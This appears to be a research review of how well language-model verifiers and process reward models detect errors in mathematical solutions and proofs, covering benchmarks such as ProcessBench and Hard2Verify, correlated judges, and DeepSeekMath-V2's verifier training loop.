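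In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could find the errors in these flawed solutions with right answers. On Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K located 28% of these errors, compared with 30% of first errors in all flawed solutions, so a right answer hardly affected its performance. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of automatic labels, found few errors overall (4.0%) and even fewer when the answer was right (1.2%).

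### Automatic and human step labels

Automatic step labels usually come from rollouts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a model finish each partial solution eight times and labelled its last step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This method can mislabel steps.

A wrong step gets a "correct" label if the model repairs the mistake later. Sun, Du and colleagues show a case where a model continues from an obvious error in step 6 and still reaches the right answer.

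Rollout labels mark a step "wrong" if all eight of the model's attempts to finish the solution from it fail. This happens to a correct step 0.4% of the time if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and 43% of the time if the chance is 10%. The labels therefore become unreliable on problems the model rarely solves, even when the answer key is correct.

The table compares reward models trained on different labels. Models of the same size have the same starting model.

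| Model size | Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| 7B | Language model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| 7B | People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| 1.5B | Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| 1.5B | Rollouts adjusted for difficulty | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
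| 1.5B | People (PRM800K) | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the same 860,000 samples and changed only the labels. The model trained on rollout labels scored 13 points higher on GSM8K than the one trained on a judge's labels, but 20 points lower on OlympiadBench. It accepted only 41% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 97%. We'd expect this if the rollout labels had trained the first model to treat sound steps in hard problems as wrong.

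The human labels cover different problems and solutions from the other labels, so human labelling alone may not explain their lead. Still, training on them gave the best olympiad scores, with less than a third of the data and only MATH problems.

Sun, Du and colleagues adjusted their rollouts for difficulty by counting a step as correct if the estimated chance of success after it was more than half the chance at the start of the problem. A step on a hard problem can therefore count as correct even if the chance of success after it is low. Their model, in the fifth row, scored about twice as high on the olympiad sets as the model trained on Math-Shepherd, but the model trained on human labels scored higher still.

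A best-of-n test would have hidden the weakness of rollout labels. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the three 7-billion-parameter models to choose among eight solutions, the rollout-trained model averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. This reverses their average order on ProcessBench, though the differences are small and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. Best-of-n counts any solution with a right answer as a success, so an evaluator can lose points by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. This is a reason for caution about the ranking gains that Sun, Yu and colleagues reported on hard MATH problems.

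Carefully filtered automatic labels can train a better step checker than human labels. For their final models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and a language model judge agreed on where the first error was. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 on OlympiadBench and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, well above the model trained on human labels. The larger version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 78.3 over the four problem sets, the best result for an open process reward model at the time.

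### Proofs by frontier models

That score fell to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, released in October 2025. Its 80 problems became public in 2024 or 2025 and come from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which have 1,860 steps in total. The experts marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error, skipped a case or used a theorem without meeting its conditions.

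One of the benchmark's tasks is the same as in ProcessBench, naming the first wrong step.

| Evaluator | ProcessBench average | Hard2Verify | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 28% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 10% | 43% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 5% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 | 1% | 98% |

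The rates reported for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B are consistent with a sample of 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, so its score seems to come from half the benchmark. If so, the model accepted 10 of the 18 correct solutions and found the first error in 23 of the 82 flawed ones. The exact score is uncertain because the sample is small, but chance could not plausibly explain a 41-point drop.

The model was better at detecting that a solution was flawed than at locating the first error. It flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions, but often not the first wrong one. For a team that only wanted a verdict on the whole proof, the model would have worked better than its score of 37.3 suggests, but it would also have rejected 44% of the correct proofs.

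Many weaker evaluators accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. When required to judge every step, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1, as described earlier, did little better. Among language models prompted to check proofs, weaker ones generally rejected fewer wrong steps and accepted slightly more correct ones. Accepting nearly everything is the worse failure for the team with the new proof, because it gives no sign that the proof is too hard for the evaluator to check.

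GPT-5 did far better. On whole solutions, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones and accepted 36 of the 42 correct ones. Even so, 10 of the 46 solutions it accepted (22%) were flawed.

More reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 for step-by-step verdicts at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. This is better evidence that written reasoning helps than the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, because only the amount of reasoning changed.

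*Hard2Verify* reports some evidence that checking is easier than solving, and suggests that evaluators may therefore not need to be as capable as the best solvers. But the evaluators' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so some of that ability may be necessary. It may also not be enough. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy.

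### Scores from 2026

Newer models were not clearly better at checking these proofs. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had them mark every step of the *Hard2Verify* solutions, a task on which GPT-5 had scored 85.8. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt and 83.9 with a longer one that also asked how severe each error was. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4.

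The lower scores show that a strong model can still miss many wrong steps, as Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of them. They do not show that newer models are worse at checking, because the prompt changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, and gpt-oss-120B also did worse with the new one.

Wang and colleagues found that combining several readings of a solution could help, depending on the method. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B that read each solution separately and then debated their findings scored 82.3, up from 69.3 for the best single copy. Pooling every flagged step captured most of that gain. Majority voting did much worse than debate because evaluators seldom flagged exactly the same steps, so many real errors failed to win a majority. This may explain why *Hard2Verify* had found almost no gain from majority voting over as many as 16 attempts by a smaller model.

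Barkallah and colleagues also pooled the errors found over repeated runs. Their method rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks the blocks separately. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, it caught about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Checking the original proofs eight times caught about as many but raised more false alarms.

The same approach caught fewer errors in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues assembled 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Eight runs together missed about 40% of these errors. They then gave the stronger GPT-5.5 16 AI-written research proofs in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. A single run of the block method found 66% of them, compared with 54% without the blocks. In this test the evaluator had to both locate and explain each error, but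 24 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), another test of proof checking, found that scoring only the final verdict substantially overestimated models' ability, because some correct verdicts rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. It also found that models still struggled most with rejecting invalid proofs, and several accepted far too many.

### More than the problems changed

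Harder problems may not be the only reason for the fall from 78.3 to 37.3, because the solvers and the question format also changed. The solvers went from open models of 2024 to some of the strongest models of 2025, whose mistakes may be subtler. About 10% of the solutions in ProcessBench answer open-ended questions, compared with 78.5% in *Hard2Verify*. If a problem has a short answer, an evaluator can solve it independently and become suspicious when the answers differ, but this doesn't work for most proofs. The two benchmarks may also have used different rules for what counted as an error.

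The declines within ProcessBench have a similar problem, because the average solver became stronger as the problems became harder. Zheng and colleagues left weaker solvers out of the harder sets, so models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 69 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions but none of the olympiad ones.

*Hard2Verify* provides direct evidence that how often evaluators catch errors depends on which model wrote the proof. All three solvers also served as evaluators, and each caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more often than errors by the other two. Problem difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because the proofs came from the same pool of problems. Zhou and colleagues varied problem difficulty and solver strength separately, which these benchmarks cannot do.

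It is also unclear how much of the loss of reliability comes from the difficulty of the training problems. Nobody measured how often the models that produced the evaluators' training solutions could solve the olympiad problems, so the difference in difficulty between training and test is unknown. Some of the loss may come from training on short answers instead of proofs. Developers can change this by training on proofs, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2.

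## Telling hard problems apart from strong solvers

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of problem difficulty and solver strength by having each of 15 models judge the answers of all 15.

The group consisted of GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 that tested knowledge and 901 that tested reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate. For each solver and problem, they picked eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible. Each verifier checked each answer in writing and gave a verdict, without seeing the answer key.

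### Harder problems and rejected right answers

Verifiers accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, in all three subject areas and for nearly every family of models. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no steady trend as difficulty rose.

The main reason seems to be that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags match again only if he picks one of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter solver got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

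To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the answer key and had it read a sample of GPT-4o's checks. On hard problems, it found a solving mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections, and the share grew with difficulty.

The same behavior may explain why the detection rate for wrong answers stayed high. A verifier that has reached a wrong answer itself will reject the right one, but it will also reject most wrong ones, because two wrong answers to a mathematics problem rarely match. They match more often in multiple choice. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and only half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on the hard language problems. With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight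 in nine wrong answers. A high detection rate on hard problems therefore doesn't show that the verifier found any errors.

Like the other models, two reasoning models (the thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but they also caught fewer wrong ones. So the finding that difficulty has no consistent effect on error detection may not apply to the evaluators developers now use for demanding work, most of which reason at length.

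### Stronger solvers and accepted wrong answers

Stronger solvers' errors were much harder to detect. As a verifier in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the solvers' errors came from the same set of problems. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, including the two reasoning models. Verifiers already accepted right answers at a high rate, which rose only slightly with stronger solvers.

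Weak solvers make errors that are easy to see. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early on and reason consistently from there. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers, and found fewer of these flaws in stronger solvers' answers.

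The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect of solver strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the fall, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong solver than from a weak one.

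Test suites show a similar result, which family resemblance can't explain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured how often faulty programs passed the original tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

The results for reward models in the same paper were more hopeful. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When the passing score was set separately for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did worse on the stronger solver, which is what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the stronger solver's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong.

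Something similar could explain the results of Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a verifier's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a strong solver's work shifts both upwards by the same amount. A shift big enough to cut detection of wrong answers from 68% to 17% would raise acceptance of right answers from 80% to 99%. A large fall in detection alongside a small rise in acceptance could therefore come from a verifier that separates right from wrong as well as before but has become too lenient. Correcting the leniency requires answers from the new solver that are already known to be right, and the team with the unproved theorem has none.

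Leniency is probably not the only reason trained evaluators become less reliable. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer by the same solver, so a general upward shift in scores would not affect the choice. On olympiad-style problems, every judge trained on weaker solvers' answers did worse on stronger solvers' answers. Retraining on the stronger solvers' answers consistently helped. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, since each pair requires a question the solver sometimes gets wrong, and the questions stronger solvers get wrong tend to be harder.

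### What a verifier's own solving skill adds

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better verifiers, in a nearly straight-line relationship. Zhou and colleagues found that this average conceals different patterns at different levels of difficulty. In mathematics:

- On hard problems, with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.
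- On medium problems (40% to 50%), extra skill helped steadily. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, while a model that solved about half reached 70%.
- On the easiest problems (90% or more), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

The last result is the clearest evidence that solving and checking are separate skills. A model can answer a problem correctly and still fail to find the flaw in someone else's argument.

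Filtering answers with verifiers also produced a plateau on hard problems. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the filter made little difference on the hardest problems, and neither improved the solvers' accuracy by more than about 10 points. None of these verifiers could reliably solve the hard problems, so the study can't show how well a verifier that can solve them would filter answers. GPT-5's results on *Hard2Verify* suggest that a much stronger verifier gets past the plateau.

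### Why weaker checkers approve frontier proofs

These findings help explain why some checkers approved nearly every step in *Hard2Verify*. If problem difficulty were the main cause, we'd expect the checkers to reject a lot of correct work. Llama-3.3-70B instead approved almost everything, which looks much more like the effect of strong solvers, though the lack of short final answers to compare probably contributed. QwQ's results on ProcessBench look more like the effect of difficulty, because it rejected many of the weaker solvers' correct olympiad solutions.

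Checkers can also approve bad proofs because they assume the statement to be proved is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of grading for university-level proofs, included an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers invented false facts to prove it. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. The paper also found that judges marked down solvers that had correctly refuted a faulty statement. This is a particular danger for the team with the new proof, since nobody knows whether its theorem is true.

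### When right answers are rare

Zhou and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers to measure both error rates well. On the hardest tasks, right answers may be so rare that the loss of precision described earlier becomes extreme. The table gives a hypothetical calculation in which the verifier always accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Accepted answers to read per right one found |
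|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 4% | 25.8 |

In the last row, 10 of the 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 8 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 990 wrong answers, so only 8 of the 206 answers it accepts are right. Its balanced accuracy is still 80%.

The last column follows a formula from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. If a share p of answers are right, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and rejects a share d of wrong ones, the number an expert must read for each right one is

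1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p × a)

When p is small, d matters far more than a. In the last row, raising d from 80% to 98% would cut the number of answers to read from 25.8 to 3.5, while raising a by the same amount would cut it only to 21.2.

Rates near 1% do occur in research. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open, and experts then evaluated the results. Of the 13 problems the project counted as addressed, five (0.7% of the 700) had seemingly new solutions by AI, and eight already had solutions in the literature. The 0.7% is a share of problems rather than of attempted answers, and solvers have improved since.

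Stronger solvers are right more often, but their errors are harder to catch. Suppose a weak solver is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. Accepted answers are right 22% of the time, 12 points better than unchecked ones. If a strong solver is right 30% of the time, but the verifier accepts 99% of its right answers and rejects only 17% of its wrong ones, accepted answers are right 34% of the time, a gain of just 4 points. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data, where filtering helped weak and medium-strength solvers most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

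Rare right answers are also hard to pick out by ranking. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a 7-billion-parameter solver make 16 attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems. At least one attempt was right on 69% of the problems, but weighted voting with a trained verifier chose the right answer on only 38%. When just one attempt was right, weighted voting picked it 5% of the time and best-of-n picked it 15%. With three or more right attempts, weighted voting succeeded 76% of the time and best-of-n 68%. Weighted voting loses its advantage over best-of-n where the solver is weakest, because a lone right answer has no other votes to support it.

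### Repeated checks and shared errors

When right answers are rare, an obvious remedy is to check each answer several times and accept it only if it passes every check. In the last row of the table above, 1% of answers are right, and a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the checks make errors independently, each one therefore multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by four.

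The final column below differs in one assumption, which is that 10% of wrong answers pass every check and each check independently accepts one in nine of the rest. A single check therefore still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall.

| Checks that must all accept | Right answers that survive | Accepted answers that are right, independent errors | Accepted answers that are right, shared blind spot |
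|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 91% | 3% |

If the checks make independent errors, using five of them turns a nearly worthless verdict into a fairly good one, but also rejects two thirds of the right answers. When the checks have the shared blind spot, adding more barely helps and eventually does harm, because they keep rejecting right answers after catching all the wrong ones they can. Even if these checks never rejected a right answer, at most 9% of accepted answers would be right.

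Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves general versions of both results: a shared blind spot caps how reliable the checks can be, and adding checks can make them less reliable. This is because the only errors that reach later checks are those the earlier ones accepted. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right and each check accepts 30% of wrong ones. After five checks, 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong if the checks' errors are independent, and 4.7% if those errors are moderately correlated (0.3).

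Judges on real panels often make the same errors. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten preference judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.5. The formula can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise these figures above about 2.6 and 4.9.

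Han recommends making the checks more different, for example by using another model family or another source of evidence. Changing the model may not be enough, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompts and training runs, although on one dataset judges from the same family shared more of them. A test suite or a formal proof checker is a more promising second check because it works differently from a model, but the hardest tasks often have neither.

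Whether repeated checks help depends on the task, and harder questions don't always make them less useful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random from a pool of eight. On MATH problems, a single verdict accepted 51% of wrong answers and the majority accepted 53%. A majority vote can't remove errors that most judges make, but these shared errors are only part of the reason. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, which raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 points.

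Nie and colleagues found that repeated votes on whole proofs soon stopped helping, so they divided the work. One prompt searches the proof, whole and in parts, for possible errors. A second prompt then judges whether each proposed error is real and serious. They compared this method with voting at settings that rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. With gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems, voting caught 36% of invalid proofs and the divided method caught 58%. If 1% of proofs were valid, an expert would have to read 100 proofs to find a valid one without a verifier, compared with about 68 accepted proofs after voting and 45 after the divided method.

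### Training bands and test difficulty varied together

Zhou and colleagues used general models as verifiers and did not train them on problems of a chosen difficulty. Their results show how verdicts change with the problem and the solver, but not how much of the verifiers' unreliability comes from training on easier problems.

Yue and Qu came closer to measuring this. They trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers on geometry problems of different difficulty levels, then used the verifiers to weight votes among 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of problems solved.

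| Verifier's training problems | Easy and medium problems solved (of 386) | Hard problems solved (of 184) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier (majority vote) | 260 | 79 |
| Easy and medium | 274 | 85 |
| All levels (average of three runs) | 269 | 98 |

The verifier trained on easy and medium problems gained 6 problems on the hard test, while the one trained on all levels gained 19. By the measure Hase and colleagues used for solvers, the easier training recovered about 31% of the gap. The verifier trained on all levels had more data as well as harder data, but one trained only on hard problems did about as well on the hard test, so difficulty probably matters more than quantity. The easy-and-medium result comes from a single run, and a gain of 6 problems is small enough to be partly luck.

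The solver got about 36% of these "hard" problems right with one attempt, so they were not extreme, and a typical one would fall inside a 20–80% filter. The verifier trained on all levels improved on majority voting by 10.5 points on these problems, but by only 4.4 points on the harder set of 441. Further training on some of those harder problems raised accuracy on 81 others from 39.5% to 44.4%, but lowered it on the older hard problems by 9.2 points. Mixing in more of the older problems recovered much of that loss.

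All these verifiers learned to predict whether the final answer was right. GPT-5.4 examined one right-answer solution for each of 195 of the harder problems and judged that only 12 were properly supported by the given facts. The verifiers may therefore have learned from hard training problems to recognise likely answers more than sound geometric reasoning.

Nie and colleagues tested a larger increase in difficulty, from competition proofs to research-level ones. They used GRPO to train the model that judges proposed errors, with data from the Putnam and other competitions. With at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, training raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 70% to 90% on new Putnam problems, but only from 58% to 62% on the research-level set. Training apparently helped much less on the research-level proofs, but the Putnam gain may be inflated. The valid proofs in that test were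 official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, so the trained model could have used differences in style to tell them apart.

Other work from 2026 trains verifiers on hard problems but doesn't compare training sets of different difficulty. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) used only problems that the starting model solved less than 20% of the time, including some it never solved, and left the choice of training problems to future work. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained its verifier on only one selection of items, dropping those on which the verifier's judgements were all right or all wrong, and tested it on problems from school mathematics to AIME.

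## Retraining a proof checker on the proofs it finds hardest

As the work gets harder, developers can keep retraining a verifier on the proofs it struggles to judge, after establishing which ones are right. An online pass-rate filter also adapts as the model changes, but it relies on an answer key, and a proof has no short answer to look up. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained a proof verifier this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). At first experts judged which proofs were right, and in the last two rounds the models made all of these judgments.

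### Training the first verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured problems from olympiads and team selection tests, and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model with no special training in proofs wrote the solutions and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and often wrong. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.

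The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then describes any flaws and gives a score. Its reward in GRPO is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the experts' score. For a proof with a fatal error, a score of 0 gives a reward of 1, a score of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a score of 1 gives 0. The middle score lets the verifier learn from such a proof even when all its scores are too generous, as long as some are 0.5 and others are 1.

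This reward gives a verifier full marks for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the flaw it reports doesn't exist. Experts therefore scored some of the verifier's analyses too, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second checker, the *meta-verifier*. It judges whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on a nonexistent flaw earned little or nothing.

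On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, though, so the true improvement may be smaller.

*AdvancedMathBench* provides a separate test of the same idea. One verifier was trained on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations, using experts' analyses as the standard. The verifier trained with explanations caught 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and the two accepted almost the same number of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to a few proofs.

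### Harder proofs of the same problems

The solver starts as a copy of the verifier and is trained to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment make up 24%. If the proof is worthless, the solver can still receive up to 0.24 for rating it as worthless, but it receives nothing for rating it as perfect. The full reward of 1 requires both a correct proof and an accurate self-assessment.

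As the solver improves, its proofs become harder to judge, and the next verifier trains on them. Shao and colleagues describe no change to the pool of problems, so the loop mainly addresses the effect of solver strength, which Zhou and colleagues linked to verifiers accepting wrong answers. It does less to address problems beyond the original pool.

Each new batch of proofs needs correct scores. The automatic labelling rule works as follows:

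1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the training set.

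Suppose a proof is meant to cover all whole numbers but works only for odd ones. Of the *n* = 16 analyses, eleven report no errors and score the proof 1, three cite an omitted calculation and score it 0.5, and two identify the missing even case and score it 0. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis *m* = 5 times. It confirms one of the two zero-score analyses all five times and the other three times, so both count as valid. This meets the requirement of *k* = 2 valid analyses, and the proof gets 0, although a majority vote of the sixteen analyses would have passed it.

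If the meta-verifier had confirmed only one of the two, the proof would have received no automatic label. If the missing case had gone undetected and the meta-verifier had rejected the reported problems with the calculation, the proof would have received a score of 1.

Shao and colleagues report that automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no figure. The automatic process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds, so those rounds presumably excluded proofs without a clear label.

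### Who judged the results

The final system combines the solver and verifier in one model. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs, checks each 64 times, and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points | Human experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% of points | Human experts |
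| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Human experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Gemini Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Its own verifier |

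The first two results reached gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The last two deserve less weight because the solver was trained to satisfy this verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not. The solver's lead could partly come from producing proofs that the verifier overrates.

The competition results are also some evidence about the verifier. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. However, only four of the 24 final proofs were not fully correct, which is too few to show much about how often the verifier approves a bad proof. Shao and colleagues add that the hardest IMO-level problems "remain challenging for our model".

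### What automatic labelling leaves out

The labelling rule can leave hard cases unlabelled or give them the wrong label. The table gives a hypothetical calculation for a proof with one fatal flaw, assuming 64 independent analyses, a requirement of two confirmed reports, no false alarms and a meta-verifier that never errs.

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Proof labelled correct | No label | Proof labelled wrong |
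|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 2% | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The labelling rule improves on pass-rate filtering for a flaw that the verifier catches 2% of the time. A 20–80% filter with 64 verdicts would almost never keep the proof, whereas the labelling rule labels it correctly more than a third of the time. But with small groups of attempts, the verifier would still rarely learn from that label.

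A wrong label does more damage than a missing one. If a flawed proof enters the training set with a score of 1, a verifier that later finds the flaw and gives the proof 0 earns no reward, so training discourages it from finding flaws, which is what it is supposed to learn. The solver gets full marks for proofs with this kind of flaw, so training pushes it to write more of them.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a proof of this kind in a test of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Three versions of the model each checked the proof eight times and gave it full marks every time. But the proof relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion.

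That proof was one of 300 in an audit that deliberately included many difficult cases. A jury of three models from other developers (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts. The counts below, calculated from the reported rates, are for a panel of two Nemotron versions that made 16 checks between them.

| Checks that must give full marks | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Other proofs accepted (of 177) |
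|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 23 | 2 |
| At least 14 | 50 | 30 |
| At least 12 | 85 | 45 |

Requiring unanimity rejected all but two of the bad proofs, and one of those two had only a minor formal defect. But it also rejected 100 of the 123 correct proofs. A labelling rule this strict would leave most correct but difficult proofs out of training. DeepSeek's rule discards fewer correct proofs because the meta-verifier can dismiss false alarms.

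### Whether confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Shao and colleagues argue that the loop can work because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In the example above, finding the flaw requires noticing that the proof never deals with even numbers. Once an analysis identifies this gap, the meta-verifier only has to check whether the proof covers even numbers. They also report that models learn meta-verification from fewer examples.

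*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on people. In the first stage, participants answered multiple-choice questions. In the second, others answered after reading two earlier answers, and in the third, another group also read two critiques of those answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%, with little change in the time each person took. Part of the gain came from using more people's work. With the same total effort as the third stage, a majority vote reached 82% from plain answers and 87% from critiques.

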